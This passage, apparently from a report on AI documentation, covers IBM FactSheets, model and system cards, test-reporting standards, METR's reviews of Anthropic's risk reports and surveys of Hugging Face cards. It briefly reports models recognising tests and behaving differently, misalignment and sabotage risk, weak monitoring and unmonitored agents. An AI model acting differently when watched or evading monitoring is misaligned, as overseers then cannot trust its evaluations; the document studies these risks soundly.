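The method also takes time. In a later paper, *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues report on trials with three IBM teams. Writers spent up to 24 working hours on a FactSheet, about half of that collecting readers' comments and revising. An earlier FactSheet for an audio classifier took about a week, according to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023). The data scientists in the trials said having a particular reader in mind helped them decide what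 to include. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from IBM's own staff and there was no comparison group.

### From public declaration to internal record

In December 2020, IBM announced plans to put FactSheets into its commercial software (Dobrin, 2020). According to *AI Factsheets*, IBM's documentation for version 5.4.0, the company stopped supporting the tool as a separate product with version 5.3.0. Customers now have to use it within watsonx.governance, a larger suite for managing AI systems that also monitors models and manages business risks. In December 2025, IBM added a risk questionnaire for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and monitoring of agents in use (*What's new for watsonx as a Service*).

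As originally hoped, the software fills in most of a FactSheet during development by automatically logging facts about the model. Users can also attach their own documents. In other respects, the product differs from the proposal.

The intended readers have changed. Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to publish FactSheets for customers, whereas IBM's documentation describes validators and approvers who use them to check models. A company can still export a factsheet for an auditor or customer, but the software does not require it to.

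The subject of a factsheet has also changed, from a whole service to a single model or prompt template (a reusable set of instructions for a language model). The software groups these factsheets under a "use case", the business problem they address. In the loan example, the payslip reader and the credit model would each have a factsheet, but someone would still have to test the two together.

Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 that suppliers could add test results but never remove any, and that every change to the service would need a new version of the FactSheet. But IBM says that in its product, a new evaluation overwrites the previous one. If a prompt template does well before release and badly afterwards, the factsheet contains only the bad result, so a reader can't see the decline. Users can keep the earlier figures by exporting a report before the new evaluation.

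The original idea of a form that suppliers complete for customers has spread further in the public sector. The city of San José founded the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, in November 2023. In March 2024 the coalition released a FactSheet for AI vendors, along with standard contract clauses. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers these two documents critical to reforming how agencies buy AI, though one of its authors works for San José. The coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, up from about 150 when it released the form. The membership count does not measure how many agencies use the form.

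Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, signed in March 2025, is openly based on IBM's examples. It includes questions that matter to a long-term customer, such as whether the vendor obtained its training data legally and whether the customer can keep an older version of the model. The sample answers adapt IBM's FactSheet for the audio classifier, and one of them is a poor guide for vendors. When asked how an agency can report bias or errors, the fictitious vendor describes a web portal with reports on "transit performance", which has nothing to do with audio and doesn't answer the question.

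### The four formats compared

| | Algorithm fact sheet or method card | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A method for training models | A dataset | One trained model | A whole service, or a model within it |
| Author | Contest entrants or engineers who know the method | The dataset's creators | The model's developers | The supplier, with facts from several roles |
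| Reader | Engineers who want to train a model; reviewers | People deciding whether to use the data | Buyers, developers and people the model affects | Customers, validators, regulators |
| Main fields | Purpose, assumptions, data preparation, hyperparameters, common failures | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance | Intended use, factors, metrics, data, results, ethical considerations | Purpose, performance, safety, security, provenance |
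| Evaluation | Suitable metrics and typical results | Errors in the data; no model results | Error rates by group and combination of groups | Tests of the service, including speed, attacks and drift |
| What it leaves out | The data and errors of a reader's own model | How a model trained on the data behaves | How the model interacts with the rest of a service | Whatever the supplier keeps secret; how customers use the output |

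The loan-scoring service could have a different fault at each level:

- **The data.** The training examples include only people to whom the lender had already given loans, so the credit model has learned nothing about the people it rejected. A datasheet would reveal this in its answers on composition and collection.
- **The method.** The training procedure replaces a missing credit history with the average one, which makes a newcomer to the country look like a typical borrower. A method card could list this as a known weakness and suggest a remedy.
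- **The trained model.** The credit model wrongly refuses older women more often than other applicants. A model card would reveal this if it gave results for combinations of age and gender.
- **The service.** Failed payslip readings become incomes of zero. A FactSheet could reveal the resulting 24% error rate for employees of small firms.

The supplier would find the payslip fault only by testing the whole service with real payslips and comparing applicants by employer size. Fairness tests don't usually compare employer sizes, so a supplier could check age, sex and race and still miss the fault. The ethics board's broader question about fairness would give the supplier more reason to look for it.

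A FactSheet could also help reveal the other three faults, since it can include datasheets, details of training, and results by group. But the supplier may answer "Proprietary", as the fingerprint company did when asked how it trained its models. The lender would then know what information to request before signing a contract.

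## System cards and the reporting of tests on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, discuss symptoms, translate contracts and operate a web browser. Its developers can't list in advance everything people will do with it, whereas the developers of a smile detector or a loan-scoring service know what their product is for.

The original model card was one or two pages long and started from the intended use, which determined which groups, error rates and test data to include. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because a use as broad as answering questions has no false positive rate. A list of out-of-scope uses also helps less, because some of the gravest risks come from people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and will ignore a warning. The software around a model, including filters, standing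 instructions and tools such as web search, can also make it refuse a request in one product and carry it out in another.

### The first system cards

The system card, a document about a complete AI system, appeared in 2022. Bordes and colleagues describe it as covering the training data, the model's architecture and the setting in which people use it. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a much longer one for the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card described how outside experts had tried to obtain dangerous answers, and compared the model's answers before and after safety training. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

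Companies use the names loosely. Google calls its documents model cards, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with much the same purpose.

### Contents and length

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five leading models of 2025 and found large differences in emphasis:

| Model | What its documentation emphasises |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, energy use, safety tests |
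| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Safety tests, including attacks by outside testers, biological and cyber risks, deception and flattery |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from models that act independently, cheating on tasks, studies of the model's internal workings, the model's own welfare |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, compression, safeguards, fine-tuning |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to manipulation, knowledge with both civilian and military uses, data and training |

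Even a card of more than a hundred pages may contain little about training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists three broad sources: public internet pages, data from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists similar sources, plus synthetic data. Neither card gives the share of data from each source, so a reader could not use them to complete the ancestry section of a safety card.

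The documents have since grown longer. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, or about 21,600 each. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words, which takes around two hours to read. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses such documents.

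Readers of two of these cards may still be unable to compare the models. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards contained dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and that companies often tested different things. Even when two companies used the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), they might have chosen different subsets of the tasks, or one might have let its model reason for longer.

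Some benchmarks have also become too easy for the leading models to show which is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, so a better model could barely score higher. Harder tests solve that problem but make it difficult to compare new models with old ones.

### Settings that change a score

In the equation from the first section, a result depends on the trained model, the metric and the test set. For a general-purpose model, that is no longer enough. A reader needs at least seven details to interpret a reported test:

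| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may have tested an early version and released a later one |
| Prompt | Changing its format can move scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by about 10% |
| Tools and effort | A model that can run code, search the web or reason for longer may solve more tasks |
| Number of attempts | Several tries give a model more chances to succeed |
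| Scoring | A program, a person or another model may judge the answers, and they can disagree |
| Comparison group | A score of 60% is impressive if experts get 40%, and less so if they get 80% |
| Uncertainty | A small test can't distinguish models with similar abilities |

The number of attempts can have a very large effect. Suppose that model A has a 0.4 chance of solving each task at every attempt, and that its attempts are independent. Its expected score with one attempt is 40%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is

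1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 1 − 0.07776 ≈ 92%

This calculation can convert a one-attempt score only if every task is equally hard for the model. Model B has a 0.7 chance on half of the tasks and a 0.1 chance on the rest. Model C always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the others.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| At least one success in five | 92% | 70% | 40% |
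| Five successes in five | 1% | 8% | 40% |

Model A ranks first under one rule and last under another. If company A advertises 92% and company C advertises 40%, a buyer can't tell whether company A's model is better or was just given more attempts.

How a test should count repeated attempts depends on how the model will be used. A programmer can ask for five versions of a program and use automatic tests to find one that works, so a single success is enough. A company that wants a model to process invoices unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. Someone seeking help with a weapon can also try repeatedly, so a test of dangerous abilities that allowed only one attempt could understate the risk, though the person would still have to recognise which answer is correct.

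Refusals further complicate tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about pathogens and correctly answers 60 of the other 70. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 60%. Without the refusals, it might have scored about 86% (60/70), assuming the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The lower figure describes what an ordinary user would get, and the higher one what someone might get by defeating the safeguards. A card should therefore state which version of the model the developers tested and whether they counted refusals as wrong answers.

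Using another model to score answers introduces errors. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right 40% of the time would appear to score 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. When the judge is a language model, the developer needs to name it, give its instructions and report how often it agrees with human graders.

A result of zero failures is also uncertain. If a model does nothing dangerous in 100 independent tests, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be almost 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. At 3%, a million similar situations in real use would produce about 30,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this about its own models.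 More tests of the same kind would narrow the statistical range but would not remove this problem.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, clearly stated the limits of a test it ran on Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic released the model. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

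A score of 50% on 38 tasks would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but METR was looking for an upper limit to the model's abilities rather than an average score. It reported that it hadn't found a limit with these tasks. It therefore also relied on trends from earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, which readers can distinguish from the test results, when it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

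### Standards for reporting a test

Several groups have proposed forms that would make such details routine. Bordes and colleagues' Eval Factsheet, for example, has 27 questions in five sections, some compulsory and others recommended:

- Basic information: who made the test, when and for what purpose
- What it evaluates: the abilities and properties it is meant to measure, and whether the model works with text, images or something else
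- How it is structured: where the questions and reference answers came from, how many there are, and whether they change over time
- How it works: the steps of the procedure, who or what judges the answers, and how much access to the model the testers need
- Quality and reliability: evidence that the test measures what it should, comparison scores, stability and known weaknesses

They tried out the form on three existing tests. According to the sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, GPT-4 judges pairs of answers and agrees with human preferences 80% of the time. The testers swap the order of the answers because a judge may favour whichever comes first. The sheet for ImageNet gives an estimate that 5% of its labels are wrong, so a model that scored 97% might be matching some of the wrong labels.

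The examples also show that a structured form can still contain vague or inconsistent answers. Under "baseline models", the HumanEval sheet states that performance varies by model, so readers have nothing to compare a score with. The MT-Bench sheet gives the number of questions as 80 but also describes the test as a continuously updated arena, apparently because the test was confused with a related public leaderboard.

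An Eval Factsheet describes the test, so many model cards can refer to the same factsheet, which saves work. But a general description of HumanEval can't include how many attempts a particular company gave its model. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about six points, and the company's settings could easily change the score by more than that.

STREAM deals with individual results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria fall into six categories:

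1. which threat the test is relevant to
2. how the testers built and scored it
3. how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities
4. how the model performed
5. how people or other models performed for comparison
6. how the developers interpreted the results

The third category matters because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. The sixth covers the reasoning that connects a score to a decision. If a developer concludes that a model is safe to release because it scored below experts, a reader needs to know whether the developer chose that threshold before or after seeing the score.

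McCaslin and colleagues provide example answers that they consider exemplary, and intend STREAM both as a checklist for developers and as a way to grade published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to grade three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on sample test questions and on the conditions under which testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose without the standard, but not whether it improves reporting.

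Developers have good reasons to withhold some test questions, since questions about weapons may be dangerous and published questions can end up in training data. Neither reason explains why a system card would omit test settings, such as the number of attempts or whether the model had access to web search.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) tries to combine such requirements. Its developers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation published between 2020 and 2025, built a five-part framework, and implemented part of it on an online platform. Between February and April 2026 they also interviewed 12 people from nine organisations, including engineers, testers and policy staff. They asked which items people needed to do their work and which were merely useful, and found that an item's importance varied with the type of reader. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each need is.

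### Late and missing cards

A reporting standard helps only if developers publish reports, and some have released models without one or published it weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the early release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Before the card was published, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

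Calling a release experimental tells users to expect faults, but it doesn't reduce the harm the model could do, and people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's reply is more convincing as an argument about catastrophic risk, because a model weaker than existing ones probably adds little new danger. Customers who build products on it still need to know how often it makes mistakes. Hendrycks addressed whether tests had taken place, but critics wanted to check the tests themselves.

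Accounts differ somewhat on how much xAI has published since. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card, but Mamirov and colleagues had already reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1 in 2025. These accounts can both be right if the earlier document was short.

A long card on release day does not guarantee outside testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. Anthropic publishes some of the industry's longest cards, but their readers depend on the company to choose both the tests and the outside testers.

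Companies also have commercial reasons to publish less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that when a critic questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety in October 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted the company's extensive reports and cards among the costly steps it had taken. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that hurries a release can delay these costs by publishing the card later. Some laws now require certain reports, which changes the incentive for the companies they cover.

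### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

A system card accompanies a release, but some risks depend on how a company uses all its models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic covers these risks in separate reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with its own internal review and a review by METR.

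Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a much larger document of 186 pages. It covers February to July 2026 and, unlike a table of test scores, makes an argument for readers to check step by step. The section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. They include:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
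- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

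In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Each improvement in capability weakens the argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An argument that training gave the model reliable goals, or that monitoring would catch bad behaviour, might still hold as capability increases. METR's agreement about the July models therefore provides little reassurance about their successors.

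METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. To see how serious the second criticism is, suppose that a reader is initially 90% sure that the risk is low, and that a company's assessment correctly concludes "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low.

| Chance of a mistaken "low" when the risk is higher | Reader's confidence after a "low" verdict |
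|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 91.4% |

The verdict in the second row is probably correct, but it hardly changes the reader's mind. An assessment is useful evidence only if its result would have been different if the risk were higher, and the number of pages doesn't show whether it would have been.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

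The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal report, so METR did not examine Anthropic's systems for it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but did not change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto could still influence which reviews the public sees.

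### More access and more redactions

METR had broader access for two further assessments, which it published on 5 November. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger that AI systems speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level of ability at which the company had said it would take extra care.

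The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't judge for themselves.

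METR could publish all of its October review. It saw more in November but had to leave much of that out. Outside checking lets readers place some of their trust in the reviewer instead of the company. This can be an improvement, since the reviewer has less to gain from a favourable result, but it doesn't give the public the same evidence the reviewer saw.

As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

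Outside reviewers also need to track changes to the documents. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how the reviews differed. METR (2026) also posted an original and an updated review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. If only the latest version remained online, readers couldn't tell which problems the company had corrected after criticism.

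An outsider can also examine several companies together and ask each the same questions, which separately written system cards do not do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. No redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

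### Whether one document can serve every reader

Researchers benefit most from long documents because they need the settings and reasoning behind a result. Long documents can also include unwelcome facts that a one-page card would probably omit. The August Risk Report disclosed a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for 11 months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Mowshowitz's blog, covers other disclosures, including ones about training directly on misaligned behaviour and about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

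A customer choosing between two models, such as a hospital, needs results for both from the same test with the same settings, but doesn't need 30,000 words on each. It also needs to test the model in its own systems, because the developer can't know which records and instructions the model will be given there or which staff will use it.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that no single report can meet every reader's needs. Investors want to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and civil society groups about harm to people. Some care about a model, others about a whole system or the company behind it. Drawing on decades of work on corporate sustainability reporting, they want companies to publish information that could change a reader's decision, in consistent formats and on a predictable schedule. The Partnership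 on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

Reporting on a fixed schedule suits company-wide risks better than individual models. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models from April to September 2026, so a yearly report would arrive after customers had switched to another version. A card published on release day and a periodic report on the company's wider risks can complement each other if the report identifies the models it covers.

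Others have tried to shorten the cards for a general audience, though Mowshowitz's analyses of individual cards can be as long as a book. Campsie and colleagues condensed each document to the size of a Pokémon card. Their card for GPT-6 Astra has a few scores, a short description of the model's strengths and a caution that the model left substantial work unfinished in business tasks. This format is much easier to read, but it has no room to explain how many attempts the model was allowed for each score or how certain the score is.

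A better arrangement would have a short summary, a table of common tests with their settings, and a detailed report, with each claim linked to its evidence. The three models with a one-attempt score of 40% show why the table matters. A member of the public might need only a sentence about reliability, but a customer and a weapons expert would look at different rows of the table. If the summary gave only one score, the company could choose the most flattering one.

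The common table would still need changes as models become too capable for its tests. Companies could report the old and new tests together for one or two releases so that readers can relate the new results to the old ones. It would also be better if someone other than the developer chose the tests and wrote the summary, because a company that discloses an embarrassing fault on page 150 may not want to repeat it in the summary.

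## How completely the documents are filled in, and whether software can write them

The leading companies publish long system cards, but most published models come from smaller teams and individuals who upload them to Hugging Face. The platform encourages them to include a model card with every upload, and its template covers training, evaluation, uses, limitations and environmental impact. Several research groups have measured the completion rate, the share of documents in which a given section is filled in.

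### Hugging Face in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the platform on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, although the paper's text also gives the figure as 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

A program then searched each card for words typical of each section. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

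| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages leave out models that had no card. Of all models on the platform, only about 6.6% had an evaluation section.

Even completed sections could lack information readers need. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in each section by theme and found performance figures in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Those figures usually covered the whole test set and weren't broken down by group. In the 100 most popular cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. Such disclaimers protect the developer without describing where the model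 fails.

The gap between sections was also widening. The completion rate for training was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the rates for limitations and evaluation were falling. The rate for environmental impact was rising too, mainly because software was filling in the section. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, which train a model and write part of its card. Without those 542, the section's completion rate would have been 0.3%.

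### Counts from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the platform had grown to 1.86 million models, and Laufer and colleagues found that 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, but the average was 436 because a few cards were very long. The longest had about 2.8 million words, and the shortest had 11 characters. The share of models with a card had risen by about 24 percentage points since 2022, but about 613,000 models still had none, more than eight times the number of models on the whole platform in 2022.

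On 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found cards for 498. They found safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%), an explicit licence for 425 and an acceptable-use policy for 106.

Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered topics in detail or only mentioned them. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety tests and 60% bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered ways to interpret the model's decisions. The 2022 figure for evaluation metrics was 15.4%, but it came from a keyword search of every card on the platform, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the cards have improved.

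### Popular models

Liang and colleagues found that popular models had more complete cards. Chae and colleagues found no such link in their sample, where the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a card contained. DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's open models were all popular, but their cards ranged from sparse to extensive.

Both findings can be true, because the two groups compared different models. Liang and colleagues compared the most popular models with all models on the platform, including experiments that hardly anyone downloaded. Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with one another. Suppose hobbyists write cards of 100 words and companies write between 200 and 800, depending on house style. If companies' models are also downloaded more, popular models will have longer cards on average. But among the top 500,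 where almost every model in this example comes from a company, card length would be unrelated to downloads.

A developer's house style seems to affect what its cards contain. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When Chae and colleagues grouped cards by the similarity of their text, the groups largely matched the developers.

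The narrower range may not be the whole explanation, because card length differed somewhat even near the top in 2022. The 100 most popular cards averaged 521 words, and the top 1,000 averaged 384. Chae and colleagues counted keywords rather than measuring length, more than three years later. Whatever the explanation, a customer in 2026 can't assume that a very popular model has a thorough card.

### What keyword counts can show

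A keyword search takes little enough work to cover every card on a platform, and researchers can repeat it with the same rules to track changes over time. It is most reliable for large differences. Search errors could not plausibly explain the gap between 2.0% for environmental impact and 74.3% for training.

It works less well for single cards. Suppose 150 of 1,000 cards have an evaluation section, and the program finds 120 of them but wrongly counts 30 others. Its count would give the correct rate of 15%, but one in five of the cards it counted would have no such section.

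Sections are likely to be missed because developers use different headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of these names, and information on evaluation under 52.

A keyword search could also produce false matches, since "We have not tested this model for bias" contains the word "bias". Nor can counting keywords show whether a statement is true. Chae and colleagues found keywords about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256 of the 500 models, but this doesn't show that anyone tested those models for such dangers. They observe that many safety sections rely on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure.

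Close reading catches more but covers far fewer documents. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* examined more than 1,200 sentences in ten model cards and ten datasheets for information that software engineers could turn into requirements. It found plenty, along with repetition and very uneven detail. Human readers also need clear rules. In a first check of the extracted requirements, one colleague disagreed with 19 of 325 and another with 35 of 317, so the researchers wrote stricter criteria and repeated the check.

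### Model cards and ethics guidelines

A completion rate depends on which sections the researchers expect to find. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) derived 43 documentation requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines and the templates for model cards, FactSheets and explainability fact sheets. They then looked for these requirements in ten model cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

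| What the document should explain | Guidelines that ask for it (of 26) | Cards that include it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the data, training and results | 11 | 10 |
| Risks of using the model | 10 | 6 |
| How the developer keeps the model accurate over time | 10 | 0 |
| Protection against outside attacks | 16 | 0 |
| Protection of people's privacy | 17 | 0 |

Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on what a model can do and how reliable it is, and neglect explainability, fairness and users' control. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each gap is, especially since half were chosen for their quality. Some gaps are reasonable. People who download a model run it themselves, so its developer often can't monitor its accuracy afterwards, and of the three templates only IBM's FactSheet includes a question about such monitoring. Leaving out privacy is harder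 to excuse, because the developer chose the training data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The surveys above count what individual cards contain, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose anywhere about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

It has 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its tests; and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked them to submit reports on their practices and gathered the information itself for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked everything the agents found. Companies could then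 clarify their practices and publish more information before the scores became final.

| Edition | Companies scored | Main source of information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team's research on six | 40.69 |

The average score fell sharply after 2024, but the averages before and after the fall are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the new edition also made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, received the lowest score, 14.

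Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of newcomers, but not of the new indicators. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest evidence that openness declined is that some companies stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. So some companies became less open, but nobody can tell from the averages by how much.

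IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not rule out that the training data included some of the test questions.

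xAI does much better under another scoring system. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search the web for documentation of 50 models and grade what they found, for less than $3 in total. The companies with the highest marks, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the marks in the automated system, while 70 of the Index's 100 points concern resources, distribution and use. A company that publishes its safety tests but little about its data or customers can do well on one and badly on the other, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without the list of questions behind it. The automated grades also depend on the judgement of three language models.

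### Why developers leave sections blank

There is little direct evidence from developers. In a Hugging Face study of its own users, cited by Liang and colleagues, people found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. To describe a limitation, a developer has to look for faults and admit to them, whereas the training settings are already in a file.

Mamirov and colleagues offer four explanations of their own:

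- Good documentation takes staff time and can reveal trade secrets.
- The facts are scattered across engineering, safety and communications teams.
- Competing templates ask for different things.
- Hardly anyone checks the result.

These are plausible, but they are an argument about incentives and not a survey of developers.

When asked for the 2024 edition of the Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so many of the earlier gaps concerned facts that they knew and were willing to share. Some gaps had simply meant "none". Several companies, for instance, stated that they had not used human labour to create training data.

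Other facts are missing from the card but available elsewhere, as an experiment in generating cards automatically shows. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, of which 926 had a card in English. Only 231 of those cards contained at least 1,000 words excluding code, and removing adapted models, near-duplicates and unsuitable pages left 48 unusually detailed cards.

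They sorted each card's text into a version of Mitchell and colleagues' template, and had a language model write a second card from the model's other files and research paper. The numbers of empty subsections, out of 48 cards, show which facts the software could find:

| Subsection | Empty in the developers' cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the training data | 20 | 7 |
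| Preparation of the test data | 36 | 20 |
| Method of estimating uncertainty | 34 | 23 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

If the generated entries are right, many developers had explained in a paper how they prepared their data, but not in the card. Software can fill such a gap. Some of the empty threshold entries were probably harmless, since a model that writes text may have no decision threshold.

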